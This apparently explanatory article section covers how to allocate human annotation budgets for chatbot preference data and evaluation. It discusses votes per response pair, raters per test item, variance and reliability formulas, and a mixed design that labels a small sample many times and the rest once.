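Single votes preserve the minority's share of the labels, but they don't ensure that the finished chatbot serves that minority. A reward model with one score per response will still rank the longer answer first, and reinforcement learning will push the chatbot towards longer answers for everyone. To serve both groups, the model needs information about which kind of answer a user wants, such as an instruction in the prompt or a written criterion attached to the label.

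### When several votes per pair are worth buying

One vote per pair is enough to estimate an average across pairs, but measuring how much people disagree about the same pair takes at least two votes, and estimating how opinion divides on a particular pair takes many more. If 30% of people prefer response A, the estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with five votes and about 10 with 20 votes. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that using more than about 20 annotators per item did little to improve measurements of polarisation between groups.

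Extra votes quickly become less useful for predicting how another person will label an item. In the emotion datasets, Wen and colleagues found that the first additional vote on an item improved predictions of a hidden annotator's label about three times as much as the second. AI annotators are a poor substitute for these votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that, on three tests of language understanding, a panel of 32 AI models reproduced the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four human labels did.

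Safety judgements can need many votes even when the majority is clear. Suppose 20% of people would find a response harmful. A majority of three raters would call it harmless 90% of the time, and about half the time none of the three would object. With 20 raters, at least one would object 99% of the time. A company whose policy is to act when a substantial minority sees harm therefore needs more than three votes per response.

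Overlapping labels are also needed to audit annotators against one another and to show which pairs in a test set have a dependable answer. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test scored by an AI judge. On 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured compliance. A developer with a stricter policy would lose points on every such prompt. Dropping pairs without consensus avoids this, and so does reporting them separately, which also shows how a model handles them.

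### How many raters a test item needs

Several recent studies examine the trade-off between rating more items and using more raters per item when the total number of ratings is fixed. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could account for human disagreement on every dataset tested, for at least one way of scoring models. The smallest sufficient total almost always used more than ten raters per item.

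Most raters judge many items, so a lenient rater shifts the ratings of all those items in the same direction. Earlier simulations treated ratings of different items as unrelated, but Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Their simulations compared two artificial models, one that answers as the human raters do and another with 30% of its answers replaced at random. The table shows the number of raters per item that worked best at the smallest budget sufficient to distinguish the models. DICES contains conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and the toxicity dataset contains social media comments.

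| Dataset and score | Rater behaviour ignored | Rater behaviour modelled |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, match to the spread of ratings | 40 raters (1,000 ratings) | 100 raters (1,000 ratings) |
| DICES, match to the most common rating | 40 raters (5,000 ratings) | 40 raters (5,000 ratings) |
| Toxicity, match to the spread of ratings | 9 raters (500 ratings) | 20 raters (1,000 ratings) |
| Toxicity, match to the most common rating | 1 rater (500 ratings) | 1 rater (2,500 ratings) |

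The exact numbers are uncertain. The simulations tested every number of raters up to ten, but only multiples of 20 after that, up to 100. When the weaker model had 20% of its answers replaced, the best numbers rose only from 80 to 100 on DICES and from 8 to 10 on the toxicity data. The simulations also drew as many answers from each artificial model as from the human raters, so some of the benefit of more raters came from measuring the models more often. A reward model that always gives a response the same score wouldn't provide that part of the benefit.

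The last row favours spreading ratings across items, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt's result for comparing two classifiers. The number of raters needed per item therefore depends on what the score measures. Many raters help most when the aim is to match the spread of opinion, but one can be enough when the aim is to match the most common answer.

Modelling rater behaviour also shows the value of having more people. If K people each rate the same N items, the variance of the average rating is

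item variance / N + rater variance / K + remaining variance / (N × K)

Suppose differences between items account for 25% of the total variance in ratings, differences between raters for 5%, and everything else for 70%. If everyone rates the same items, the best way to use 1,000 ratings is to have about 14 people rate 71 items each. But if 1,000 people each rated a different item, the variance of the average rating would be about eight times lower. Hiring that many people is rarely practical, but a company can get part of the benefit by giving more annotators fewer items each.

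### A mixed design

A company that wants both training data and a measure of disagreement can label a small sample many times and everything else once. With a budget of 30,000 labels, it could divide the work as follows.

1. One hundred annotators with varied backgrounds label 40 pairs each from a set of 200, so every pair gets 20 labels.
2. After a week or more, each annotator labels ten of those pairs again, with the responses in the opposite order.
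3. The remaining 25,000 labels go to 25,000 new pairs, one each, under the best working conditions the company can afford.

The first two steps use a sixth of the budget. The 1,000 repeats are enough to estimate average self-agreement to within about three percentage points, but ten per person are far too few to estimate each individual's. For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

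If annotators agree with themselves barely more often than with one another, their choices are unstable, and the company should improve the instructions or offer a "can't decide" option. If they agree with themselves much more often, the company should check the contested pairs for factual mistakes. If it finds any, it should send similar pairs to specialists. If the annotators differ in taste, it can keep collecting one label per pair from a varied pool or add a criterion to each prompt.

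The right number of votes in the sample depends on how much people differ. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawings, used a pilot with 30 drawings to set this number. If ratings by two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Reliability is the expected correlation between the average rating from k people and the average from another k people. Reaching 0.75 takes five ratings if ρ is 0.39, 12 if it is 0.2 and 57 if it is 0.05. When ρ is low, writing a clearer question is probably a better use of the budget than adding raters.

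The design assumes that the heavily labelled sample resembles the rest of the data. If 2% of pairs concern politics, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four of them, so the company needs a separate sample for any subject on which it expects people to be divided. The design also assumes that the annotators resemble the people whose preferences matter, since 20 votes from similar people can't show what others want. The company should assign the single-label pairs to annotators at random within each subject. Otherwise, an apparent difference between subjects could be due to who labelled them. Single labels are the better choice for the other 25,000 pairs only if new pairs are cheap and the remaining errors are mostly random.
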